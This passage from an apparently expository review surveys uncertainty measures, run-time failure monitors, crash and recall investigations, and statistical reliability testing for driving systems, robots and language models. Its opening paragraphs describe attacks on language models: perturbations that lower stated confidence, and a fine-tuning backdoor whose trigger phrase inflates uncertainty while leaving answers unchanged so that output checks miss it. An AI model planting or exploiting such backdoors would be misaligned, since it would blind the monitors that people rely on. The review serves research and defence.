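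Other attacks target the uncertainty. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) searched for synonyms, typing errors and added phrases that lower a model's stated confidence. The attacks reduced average confidence by up to 30% and often changed the answers as well. Most of the defences tested were ineffective or made matters worse. Lower confidence gives a tester false alarms, which are less dangerous than hidden failures.

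Bakman and colleagues instructed models to be confident and avoid hesitation. This made many uncertainty measures worse at separating right from wrong answers, although measures based on comparing samples were less affected. Typing errors and earlier conversation did little harm. A developer who adds such an instruction to make a product sound decisive could weaken its monitoring even with no attacker involved.

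An attacker who can fine-tune a model can plant the effect in its weights. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, trained four models of 7 to 34 billion parameters on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. When a question contained a trigger phrase, the training pushed the options' scores towards equality while keeping the original answer on top. Entropy rose on 97% to 100% of the test questions with the trigger, counting any rise, however small. Accuracy on ordinary questions stayed about the same. As with Galil and El-Yaniv's attack on image classifiers, checking only the model's answers would not reveal the change.

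### Open questions about current models

The extra computation for repeated runs seems better justified for text than for images. A single softmax output usually matched or beat dropout on ordinary images, but in Farquhar and colleagues' tests on text, comparing several answers clearly beat entropy over wordings. The top-five average for code is an exception. Using a second model helps in both fields, as long as it doesn't share the first model's mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors.

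These experiments mostly used small models with public weights, and none used the strongest models of late 2026. Many of the measures need token probabilities or activations, which a company selling access to a model may not provide. The tasks were short, with answers that could be checked against a reference text or a set of tests. An agent that edits many files over several hours can reach the same result in different ways, so comparing wording or a single output is not enough to decide whether two attempts agree.

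## Evidence from simulated driving, robots and systems in use

An agent that edits files for hours may correct a mistake before anyone sees the result, and a self-driving car may also recover from one. A car at 45 mph whose camera takes 12 pictures a second travels less than two metres between pictures, so missing a pedestrian in just one picture may do no harm. The experiments described so far mostly scored each answer separately. Studies of simulated cars and robots evaluate what the whole system did, and crash and recall data record it for systems in use.

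### Wrong outputs and system failures

A later picture, a second sensor or a safe stop can absorb a wrong output. But small errors can also add up. Suppose a car travels at 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second, and heads one degree too far to the left. Each second it drifts

$$13.4 \times \sin 1^\circ \approx 0.23 \text{ metres}$$

By the next camera image the car has drifted only 2 centimetres, and nobody would call the steering wrong, but after five seconds it has drifted more than a metre and may be leaving its lane.

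In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019) point out that the ideal steering angle in a new situation is generally unknown, and that the right angle for a bend depends on the car's speed. They therefore define a misbehaviour as a case where the network's outputs cause the overall system to violate its requirements. In a simulator, this definition also removes the need for a human oracle, because the program can record whether the car left the road or hit something.

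### From an uncertainty score to an alarm

A run-time monitor scores each input while the system is in use and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold, so that the system can stop or hand over to a person. Developers don't know in advance which failures will occur, so they can't set the threshold by comparing failures with normal operation. Weiss and Tonella (2021), in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, set it from ordinary data alone. They choose an acceptable false alarm rate, say 10%, and set the threshold so that 10% of correctly classified validation images score above it.

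They tested such monitors on image classifiers, without a simulator. The table shows their results for the top softmax score at a 10% false alarm rate.

| Images | Accuracy without a monitor | Share of images accepted | Accuracy on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| MNIST, corrupted | 74% | 48% | 96% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 81% | 75% | 97% |
| Traffic signs, corrupted | 79% | 70% | 97% |
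| ImageNet, ordinary | 74% | 79% | 84% |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 50% | 54% | 75% |

The monitor made the accepted answers more accurate in every case, but the 10% false alarm rate held only for data like the validation set. Of every 100 corrupted digits, the network classified 74 correctly. The monitor accepted 48 digits, about 46 of them correct, so it rejected about 28 of the 74 correct answers, a false alarm rate of about 38%. It also rejected about 24 of the 26 wrong answers.

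Whether refusing inputs is worthwhile depends on what the system can do with them. A photo service can ask a person to label a refused image, but a car on a motorway can't stop every time it refuses one. The car also needs warnings early enough to act on them. Weiss and Tonella found no measure that was best on every dataset and recommend comparing monitors on the system that will use them.

### Predicting failures in a driving simulator

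Stocco and colleagues built SelfOracle to monitor driving, and Riccio and Tonella later used it to validate generated images. SelfOracle scores each camera image by the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on normal driving, without using the driving network. It averages the error over several recent images so that a single unusual image does not trigger an alarm. It sets the alarm threshold by fitting a statistical distribution to the errors from normal driving.

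The researchers trained three driving networks in simulated sunshine and tested them on three tracks, in the same sunshine and then in darkness, rain, snow, fog and combinations of these. They divided the recorded drives into windows of about three seconds. To count as a success, an alarm had to come in the window that ended about four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. These are the results for one of the two best autoencoders:

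| Intended false alarm rate | Failures caught | False alarms, altered conditions | False alarms, normal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 405 of 526 (77%) | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| 1% | 294 of 526 (56%) | 5.2% | 0.2% |

(The paper's introduction pairs the 77% with a false alarm rate of 1%, but the two figures belong to different thresholds.)

These rates are per window, and even a low rate can mean frequent false alarms for a passenger. A rate of 4.6% means roughly one false alarm per minute of ordinary sunny driving. The stricter threshold reduces this to about one every 25 minutes but misses 44% of the failures. In altered conditions, the looser threshold produced 1,432 alarms, of which 1,027 (72%) were not followed by a failure. This happened despite an AUC-ROC of 0.92 because most windows did not precede a failure.

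SelfOracle did almost as well when it had to warn six seconds ahead. Stocco and colleagues are cautious about this result because the simulated weather changed gradually. SelfOracle may have detected the bad weather rather than the approaching crash.

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, tested monitors that use steering networks. A steering network outputs an angle instead of class scores, so it has no PCS or softmax entropy. They measured uncertainty as the variance of the angle across dropout runs or across the networks in an ensemble. The 265 failures in their tests came from extreme weather, milder weather, and deliberately faulty networks driving in sunshine. The table averages the results over these three groups and over warnings one, two and three seconds before a failure.

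| Monitor | Failures caught | Alarms that were correct | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 runs | 92% | 37% | 13.6 ms |
| Ensemble of 5 | 94% | 78% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 10 | 96% | 79% | under 5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 94% | 96% | 17.7 ms |
| SelfOracle | 79% | 60% | 12.8 ms |

Ensembles did best, and a small one was also the fastest. Dropout caught nearly as many failures but raised far more false alarms, and increasing the number of runs to 128 did not help. The ensemble of ten caught every failure one second ahead but only 88% of them three seconds ahead, the time a car at 30 mph takes to cover 40 metres.

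SelfOracle caught only 57% of the failures by faulty networks, while the ensemble of ten caught 95%. Its autoencoder probably scored the sunny images as normal until the car had strayed from its usual position. A measure of atypicality is weak when the fault is in the network and the input is ordinary.

The ensemble's result is harder to interpret. Grewal and colleagues took recorded drives from an earlier study and trained new networks to compute the uncertainty, so the ensemble apparently consisted of sound networks monitoring a faulty one as it drove. That could be a useful design, but it does not show that a faulty network's own uncertainty reveals its fault. The figures are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose each method's best threshold and configurations using the same failures on which they report results.

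### Robots that follow instructions

More recent work applies the same approach to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and output a robot's movements. Many of these models output continuous movements without probabilities. A tester can run such a model repeatedly and compare the movements, but this mostly measures randomness in how one fixed model generates them.

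Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, make small random changes to the model's weights and measure how much the resulting movements differ. The method resembles Monte Carlo dropout and needs no extra training. On LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated tasks with altered conditions, it had the highest average AUC-ROC of the methods they tested and consistently beat repeated sampling from the unchanged model. They describe its result on a real robot handling an unfamiliar object only as competitive.

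A robot's run also produces hundreds of scores, which a monitor has to combine. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) argues against the common practice of averaging them. Suppose a failed run has an uncertainty of 0.1 for 195 steps and 0.9 for the five steps in which the robot loses its grip. Its average is

$$\frac{195 \times 0.1 + 5 \times 0.9}{200} = 0.12$$

If uncertainty is averaged over a whole run, a successful run with a steady uncertainty of 0.15 would look riskier than a failed run with a short burst of high uncertainty. Taking the highest average over any five consecutive steps gives 0.9 for the failed run and 0.15 for the successful one. But successful runs can also contain harmless bursts, so this method gives more weight to jerky movements and to the joints that matter most for the task. It predicted failures substantially better in simulation. Grewal and colleagues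 also used the maximum in each window, because averages had given less promising results in earlier work.

### What a simulator cannot show

In the driving studies, the researchers chose how much fog and snow the cars drove through, so the number of failures doesn't show how often a car would fail on real roads. The share of correct alarms also depends on this choice, and it will be lower if dangerous conditions are rarer in real use than in the experiment.

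Both driving studies scored alarms on recorded drives, so no alarm slowed a car or asked a person to take over. The results therefore don't show how many crashes the monitors would have prevented. A sudden stop can itself cause a crash, and a driver who has been looking elsewhere needs time to understand the situation. The cars also only had to stay on a track at up to 30 mph, and Grewal and colleagues leave urban driving to future work.

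Better graphics and more traffic would address some of these problems. But Weiss and Tonella point out that no simulator can reproduce unexpected conditions, because developers must anticipate a condition to simulate it.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists the system's successive classifications of her. Such lists are rare in public records. All but the first classification came from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

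| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
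| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system detected the woman in time but never classified her as a pedestrian. That error need not have been fatal, since a car should avoid a bicycle too. But each time the classification changed, the system predicted her path without using her earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated her as a new, stationary object while she walked steadily across the road. The system was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

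The system could brake at up to 7 m/s², but a limit on sudden changes meant it needed 1.4 seconds to reach that rate. Stopping from 44.6 mph would have taken about 42 metres. The car was still nearly 50 metres away when the system first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, so immediate braking might just have stopped it in time.

Instead, the system recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had added a one-second delay before emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The operator received no warning during that second. The system was also designed not to brake hard if it could no longer avoid the collision, so after the delay it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at about 39 mph.

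A monitor that counted changes in classification might have given a warning, since it would have registered two of them more than four seconds before impact. But the table gives no confidence scores, so we can't tell whether PCS or any similar measure would have been low. It also does not show how often the system changed its classifications of harmless objects, so we can't estimate how many false alarms such a monitor would raise.

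A better classifier was only one of several possible safeguards. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's path, that braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so they probably overstate the benefit.

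### Investigations and recalls in 2026

A US regulator is investigating a run-time monitor that is already in use. Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving, has a component that should detect when glare, dust or fog impairs its cameras and warn the driver. In March 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an engineering analysis of this component, covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. An NHTSA summary of the preliminary investigation, which began in October 2024, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal.

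CleanTechnica (2026), an energy and transport news site, quotes NHTSA's concern that both the original monitor and an updated version fail to detect poor visibility or to warn drivers appropriately. The car news site CarScoops reports that in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the alert came only just before impact, if at all. The investigation is not a finding that the cars are defective, but if NHTSA's concerns are right, the monitor failed in much the same way as an alarm that comes too late in a simulator.

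Waymo's driverless taxis have made mistakes in situations that most drivers would handle easily. In November 2026 the company issued two recalls. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that they covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, after some had entered closed freeway lanes and some failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. California had barred the taxis from its freeways days earlier, according to Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars driving past ramp-closure signs.

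These reports describe what the cars did but not why. A car that drives past a closure sign may have failed to detect the sign, or may have detected it but planned the wrong route. An uncertainty measure on the network that recognises signs might help in the first case but not in the second.

Another Waymo case shows how hard it is to confirm that a repair worked. The company recalled its software in December 2025 after its taxis drove past stopped school buses. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that in November 2026 the agency began to examine whether the new software had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after Waymo said it had installed the software everywhere. The timing suggests that the repair may not have worked, but a count of incidents alone can't confirm this, because the period after the repair may have been longer, the fleet may have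 driven more miles, and people may have been more likely to report a taxi passing a school bus.

### Faults that developers find

Humbatova and colleagues' taxonomy lists causes that developers had found themselves, whereas crash investigators start from a failure and look for its cause. The taxonomy contains 92 types of fault, according to *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024). The researchers checked it by surveying 21 developers they had not interviewed.

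Humbatova and colleagues also suggested using the taxonomy to create realistic artificial faults. The faulty driving networks in Grewal and colleagues' study came from a tool based on this idea. Such faults let a tester check whether a monitor responds to a badly trained network as well as to bad weather.

The programs in collections of real faults are still far simpler than the software in a self-driving car. Some of those described in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* are tiny, including one with only 13 training examples. Faults also occur together. One digit classifier had the wrong activation function, the wrong loss function, and a poorly chosen learning rate and number of training rounds. A tester who saw only its wrong answers could hardly tell which of the four faults caused them.

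### Incidents compared with adversarial tests

The Tempe investigation and the 2026 cases involve glare, closed lanes, hand signals and a pedestrian where the designers did not expect one, but they describe no attacker. Adversarial tests alter one image at a time and check only its label. Running BIM or DeepFool on Uber's classifier might have revealed that its labels were unstable, but would not have revealed the rule that made the system ignore the pedestrian's earlier positions.

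In Tempe, the classification changed repeatedly within about a second, while the scene probably changed only a little between readings. This may resemble an adversarial failure, since a network that is sensitive to small attacks may also be sensitive to small natural changes. The NTSB's table does not include the sensor data needed to test this. The lack of reported attacks does not show that attacks don't matter, since crash investigators may not look for them and attackers may become more interested as driverless cars spread.

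### What incident records leave out

Incident records leave out nearly all the cases where a system was right. Suppose a visibility monitor warns drivers in time for 99 of 100 dangerous patches of fog and misses the other, which ends in a crash. The crash records contain only the missed warning, so the monitor appears to fail every time. A very poor monitor could produce the same record if drivers usually noticed the fog themselves.

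The records also miss some failures. According to CarScoops, Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying relevant crashes consistently, so the count of nine may be too low. The records are even less likely to include wrong outputs that a later picture corrected.

The Tempe investigation is unusual because it shows roughly how much driving preceded the crash. Uber's test cars had travelled that route about 50,000 times. But they presumably used many versions of the software, and we can't tell from this figure how often the system misclassified a pedestrian without consequences. To evaluate an uncertainty measure in use, a company would need to record the measure's score on ordinary trips as well as before crashes, and check a random sample of the ordinary trips for mistakes that caused no harm.

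## Statistical estimates of reliability in use

A company deciding whether to release a network needs to know how often it will fail in use. The methods described so far are mostly designed to find failures, and the number they find depends heavily on how long and how cleverly someone searched. A random sample of ordinary trips would reveal harmless mistakes and show how often they occur.

In *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2019; a different Li from the one who proposed the dual score) distinguish debug testing, which searches for failures, from operational testing, which estimates how often they occur. Their example is a hospital that wants to classify MRI scans with a network trained abroad. The hospital has to find out how well the network works on its own patients and equipment, and labelling some scans correctly may require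 a biopsy.

### The chance of failure on the next input

An operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs a system will meet in use. The probability of failure per demand is the chance that the system fails on one input drawn from that distribution. For a classifier, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, write it as

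$$\lambda = \int I(x)\, Op(x)\, dx$$

where $Op(x)$ is the operational profile and $I(x)$ is 1 if the network misclassifies $x$ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a network misreads 0.1% of road signs by day and 2% at night. For a driver who meets 90% of signs by day,

$$\lambda = 0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.02 = 0.0029$$

For a driver who meets half of them at night, the failure rate is 0.0105, more than three times as high, although the network is the same. A failure rate is therefore incomplete without a profile. A tester doesn't need a formula for the profile and can instead draw inputs at random from recordings of the intended use.

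### How many tests without a failure?

If the failure probability is $p$, the chance of passing $n$ independent tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To show with confidence $C$ that the failure probability is below $p$, the tester needs enough passes that such a run would have a chance of at most $1 - C$ if the true probability were $p$ or higher:

$$(1-p)^n \le 1 - C \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

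At 95% confidence this is roughly $3/p$. The last column assumes five seconds per label.

| Failure probability to rule out | Tests, all passed | Labelling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 25 minutes |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4 hours |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 42 hours |
| 0.00001 | 299,572 | 416 hours |

If a test fails, the tester needs a longer run. Ruling out a failure probability of 0.001 or higher takes about 4,740 tests with one failure allowed, and the tester must set that allowance before starting. Even at a stricter target of 0.0001, a service that classifies a million pictures a day would misclassify about 100 of them.

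The calculation depends on four assumptions, the first of which is that the tests are independent draws. A car's camera that takes 12 pictures a second records 2,995 pictures in about four minutes, but they may all show the same stretch of road in the same light, in which case they count as far fewer than 2,995 independent tests.

The test inputs must also be sampled from the operational profile, the distribution of inputs expected in use. Developers often collect equal numbers of each class so that the network learns them all, but Zhao and colleagues point out that such a dataset may not represent future use.

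The third assumption is that the oracle is perfect, meaning that every label is correct. If people mislabel one picture in 1,000, a set of 2,995 will contain about three wrong labels. Most of these will make correct answers look like failures, and people can fix them by rechecking the apparent failures. But a wrong label can also hide a failure if the person made the same mistake as the network, and nobody rechecks tests that passed.

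Finally, the network must stay the same, since the result applies only to the weights that the tester used.

### Billions of hours and miles

This method cannot practically demonstrate very low failure rates, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed for ordinary software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. In a 2011 retrospective, they recalled writing the paper because some safety-critical systems were required to have a failure probability below $10^{-9}$ per hour. By the formula above, demonstrating this takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years for a single system. In 1993 they also considered other evidence, such as models of how reliability grows as developers fix faults, and arguments from good engineering practice. Combining these sources would raise the level of reliability that engineers can demonstrate, but not nearly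 to the level required.

Driving has a less extreme reliability target but the same problem. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) compares driverless cars with the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that demonstrating this rate at 95% confidence takes 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

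Measuring the fatality rate takes much longer than ruling out a high one. Estimating it to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, because the relative margin of error for $k$ random events is about $1.96/\sqrt{k}$. At the human fatality rate, the same 100 cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that number, which would take 400 years.

A December 2025 message in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, questions the assumption that the fleet has only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years. This is a good reply to the 400-year estimate, but the public would be taking part in the test. A manufacturer would also have to leave the software unchanged for 14 years, or argue that the miles driven by old versions count as evidence for the new one.

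### Correcting for how the tests were chosen

Random sampling finds few failures in a good network, so testers prefer to label uncertain inputs first. Suppose 10,000 recorded inputs include 100 failures, and the 500 most uncertain inputs contain 80 of them. A tester who labels only those 500 sees a failure rate of 16%, but the true rate across all 10,000 is 1%.

The 500 labels alone can't correct this, because they contain no information about the other 9,500 inputs. The tester therefore also labels a random sample of $m$ of the others. If $k$ of these are failures, the estimated rate is

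$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{80 + 9{,}500 \times k/m}{10{,}000}$$

With $m = 500$, the sample will contain about one failure on average. If it contains one, the estimate is $(80 + 19)/10{,}000 = 0.99\%$. If it contains none, the estimate is 0.80%, but as many as 55 failures could easily remain among the 9,500, so the tester should not conclude that the uncertain inputs included all the failures.

The estimate is right on average, however well the uncertainty measure works, but a good measure makes it more precise. In this example the standard error is 0.19 percentage points, compared with 0.30 for 1,000 labels drawn at random from all 10,000 inputs. Random sampling would need about 2,160 labels to reach the same standard error, and would find about 10 failures in its first 1,000 labels instead of 81.

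### Sampling by confidence

Li and colleagues tested a similar method, which they call confidence-based stratified sampling. They divided the inputs into the 80% with the highest confidence, the next 10% and the lowest 10%, and took 20%, 40% and 40% of the labels from these groups. The final estimate weights each group by its share of the inputs.

For three MNIST digit classifiers trained and tested on ordinary images, the variance of the estimate was 0.20 to 0.38 times that of random sampling, and the number of labels needed falls in the same proportion. Li and colleagues then swapped two labels in the training data, for example by labelling every 8 as a 0 and every 0 as an 8. The retrained networks misread those digits confidently, and the variance rose to between 2.9 and 3.8 times that of random sampling.

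The size of this penalty is easy to explain. If confidence has nothing to do with correctness, all three groups have the same failure rate, and the variance relative to random sampling is

$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.2} + \frac{0.1^2}{0.4} + \frac{0.1^2}{0.4} = 3.25$$

The method uses only a fifth of the labels on four fifths of the inputs, which is inefficient if those inputs fail as often as the rest. The weighted estimate is still right on average, but it could be far off when the sample is small.

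Li and colleagues' main proposal is to select a small sample in which the outputs of the last hidden layer are distributed as they are in the full set, without using confidence scores. The method starts with 30 random inputs and repeatedly adds five more, each time choosing the best of 300 random groups. Across 20 experiments on digits, steering angles and ImageNet photographs, the variance of its estimates was 0.38 to 0.71 times that of random sampling, so it typically needed about half the labels. The saving was smallest, about 30%, for a LeNet-5 that was 98.7% accurate.

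Li and colleagues treat this estimate as unbiased, but that is harder to guarantee than for weighted sampling because the method doesn't track each input's probability of being selected. The method is also designed to select a representative sample, so it finds few failures.

### Finding failures while estimating their rate

Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, designed DeepEST both to estimate reliability and to find failures. The earlier experiments on fine-tuned language models used it to find failures. DeepEST picks the first input at random. For each later pick, it uses a weighted draw that favours suspicious inputs with probability 0.8, and otherwise picks at random from all the remaining inputs.

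To remove the bias, DeepEST divides each new result by the chance of selecting that input. Let $N$ be the number of inputs, $F$ the number of failures already found, $q$ the chance of selecting the new input at that step, and $y$ equal to 1 if it fails and 0 if it passes. The estimate from that step is

$$z = \frac{1}{N}\left(F + \frac{y}{q}\right)$$

and the final estimate averages these values over all the steps. A failure that had a 1 in 500 chance of selection counts as 500 failures, and one that had a 1 in 10,000 chance counts as 10,000. On average, $y/q$ equals the number of failures not yet found.

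The random draws ensure that even a confident mistake has some chance of selection, but selecting one can change the estimate sharply. If one input among 10,000 has almost no weight in the weighted draw, its chance of selection on each draw is about $0.2/10{,}000$, or 1 in 50,000. Finding one such failure in a run of 200 labels raises the final estimate by 2.5 percentage points.

Guerriero and colleagues compared several versions against random sampling, using 200 labels and repeating each experiment 30 times. One version uses only the top softmax score. Another multiplies that score by one minus a rescaled surprise score, so an input with a score of 0.9 and a surprise of 0.3 gets $0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63$. The table shows the average number of failures found and the squared error of the estimate divided by that of random sampling, so a ratio below 1 is better.

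| Network and dataset | Failures in all 10,000 images | Found: random | Found: score | Found: combined | Error: score | Error: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet5, MNIST | 95 | 1.9 | 44.6 | 11.9 | 1.2 | 0.13 |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 132 | 2.8 | 65.1 | 24.1 | 1.6 | 0.06 |
| ConvNet12, CIFAR-10 | 1,934 | 37.9 | 106.1 | 70.8 | 1.6 | 0.36 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 641 | 12.6 | 85.0 | 24.9 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
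| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 2,952 | 57.3 | 131.2 | 108.7 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

The version that found the most failures was less precise than random sampling on all five networks. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, an estimate from 200 random labels should differ from the true accuracy by about 1.7 percentage points, so the softmax version's estimate was probably off by nearly 5. The combined version found fewer failures but was much more precise on three networks. Its worse results on the other two may be due to chance, since there were only 30 repetitions.

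Guerriero and colleagues report finding 5 to 30 times more failures with the same number of labels. In the table, the softmax version found 2 to 24 times as many failures as random sampling, with the largest gains on the most accurate networks. The main benefit is finding more failures per label, and a tester who only wants to estimate the failure rate may need just as many labels.

### Dividing the input space into cells

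All these methods test only recorded inputs. Zhao and colleagues also test the area around them. They divide the input space into small cells and estimate two numbers for each cell $i$: the probability $Op_i$ that the next input falls in it, and the share $\lambda_i$ of inputs in the cell that the network misclassifies. The overall failure probability is then

$$\lambda = \sum_i Op_i\, \lambda_i$$

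Suppose there are only three cells, with probabilities of use of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and misclassification rates of 0.1%, 2% and 50%. The weighted sum is $0.0009 + 0.0018 + 0.0050 = 0.77\%$, whereas a plain average of the three rates is about 17%.

Their main example is a set of points in a square, each belonging to one of two classes. The closest points from different classes are 0.004013 apart, so they choose cells with sides of 0.004, which gives $250 \times 250 = 62{,}500$ cells. They assume that all points in a cell have the same correct label. One labelled point is then enough to judge any number of new points in its cell without further human work.

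Many cells contain no labelled point. For these, the method samples points from the cell and takes the network's most common answer as correct. This is the weakest step, because if the network misclassifies a whole cell, the method counts the cell as entirely right. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't detect such regions and suggest having people label inputs from them once there is a way to locate them.

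The method also assumes that the collected data represent the operational profile, that inputs are spread evenly within each cell, and that the errors in the cell estimates are independent.

For the points in the square, the estimated failure probability was 0.49%, but the network misclassified 1.80% of its test points. If the test points come from the operational profile, both figures estimate the same quantity, so the gap suggests that an assumption is wrong. Zhao and colleagues regard their estimate as a middle point between test error and robustness. The reported upper bound of 0.4899% also looks too low. Their formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, which gives about 0.88% with the listed variance of 0.000004. The published bound matches the formula only if the listed variance is actually a standard deviation.

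Images have far too many dimensions to divide their input space into cells directly. Even halving each of the 784 pixel ranges of an MNIST image gives $2^{784}$, or about $10^{236}$, cells. Zhao and colleagues therefore compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers with an autoencoder, divide that smaller space into cells, and examine only the cells with the highest probability of use. They decode images from each of these cells and test small changes to them.

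| Dataset | Test error | Average misclassification per cell | Weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.4% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

On MNIST, weighting made a large difference because the network was more robust in the cells where inputs would fall most often. The CIFAR-10 figure is nearly three times the test error. It probably reflects the size and type of changes tested around each image more than the failures users would encounter.

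### Operational adversarial examples

The same idea can guide the search for failures. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) defines operational adversarial examples as those relatively likely to occur in use. This is stricter than requiring them to look natural. A photograph of a stop sign half buried in sand may look natural, but a car in Norway will rarely encounter one.

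A 1984 study of ordinary software found that about a third of the bugs would each take around 5,000 years of normal use to appear. Fixing such a bug barely changes the failure rate. By the same reasoning, a thousand adversarial examples from rarely used parts of the input space may matter less to users than one from a common situation.

The paper proposes a procedure that estimates the operational profile, picks starting images that are common in use and that the network is likely to get wrong, and searches around them for natural-looking failures. The developer then retrains the network and estimates its reliability again, repeating these steps until the reliability is good enough. The paper reports no experiments, so it gives no evidence of how much the procedure would reduce the failure rate for a given budget.

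### Safety arguments

A failure probability for one network does not show that the whole system is safe. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power connect component reliability to system safety with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extends Zhao and colleagues' method to support such arguments. This Dong is not the one who compared coverage with robustness.

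The analysis starts from a possible accident and works backwards through a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of component failures that could cause it. One example is an underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and cables. If its network misclassifies an object, the vehicle may plan a bad route and come too close to it.

Suppose this happens only if the network misclassifies the object and a separate sonar alarm also fails. If the designers accept one such event in 100,000 encounters and the alarm fails once in 100, the network may fail once in 1,000:

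$$0.001 \times 0.01 = 0.00001$$

The tester then needs 2,995 passes instead of almost 300,000. However, multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the two failures are independent. If a thin cable is hard for both the camera and the sonar to detect, they will fail together more often than calculated.

Dong and colleagues' estimates also show that a network can become more robust but less reliable. Training on adversarial examples improved the estimated reliability of their networks for digits, small photographs and underwater objects. For a ground robot that reads traffic signs, the same training cut the average precision on ordinary test images from 0.98 to nearly 0.81, and the estimated reliability got worse.

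Someone still has to choose the acceptable accident rate. Dong and colleagues describe several principles in use for doing this, such as the French rule that a new railway system must be at least as safe as a comparable existing one, and the British rule that risks must be as low as reasonably practicable. They favour comparison with human performance, but found too little data on how often divers or remote operators have accidents.

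### Language models

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies operational profiles to language models. It groups tasks into areas such as coding and reasoning, estimates the success rate in each, and weights that rate by how often users ask for such tasks.

The weights can matter more than the choice of model. GPT-4o answered 90.9% of questions correctly on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, but only 55.2% on RACE-H, a set of school reading tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% on BoolQ and 84.0% on RACE-H.

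| Share of BoolQ in use | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 89% |
| 10% | 59% | 85% |

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also estimate the chance of completing several tasks without a failure. If each task has an 87% chance of success, ten in a row have a chance of $0.87^{10} \approx 25\%$. When the success rate itself is uncertain, they average over its plausible values. In the simplest version, which treats all success rates as equally plausible beforehand, the chance of passing the next $n$ tasks after $N$ passes and no failures is

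$$\frac{N + 1}{N + n + 1}$$

After 2,995 passes, the chance of another 2,995 without a failure is only about 50%. The full method uses a range of starting beliefs instead of one and reports a range of results. It also uses results on one type of coding task to adjust the estimate for another.

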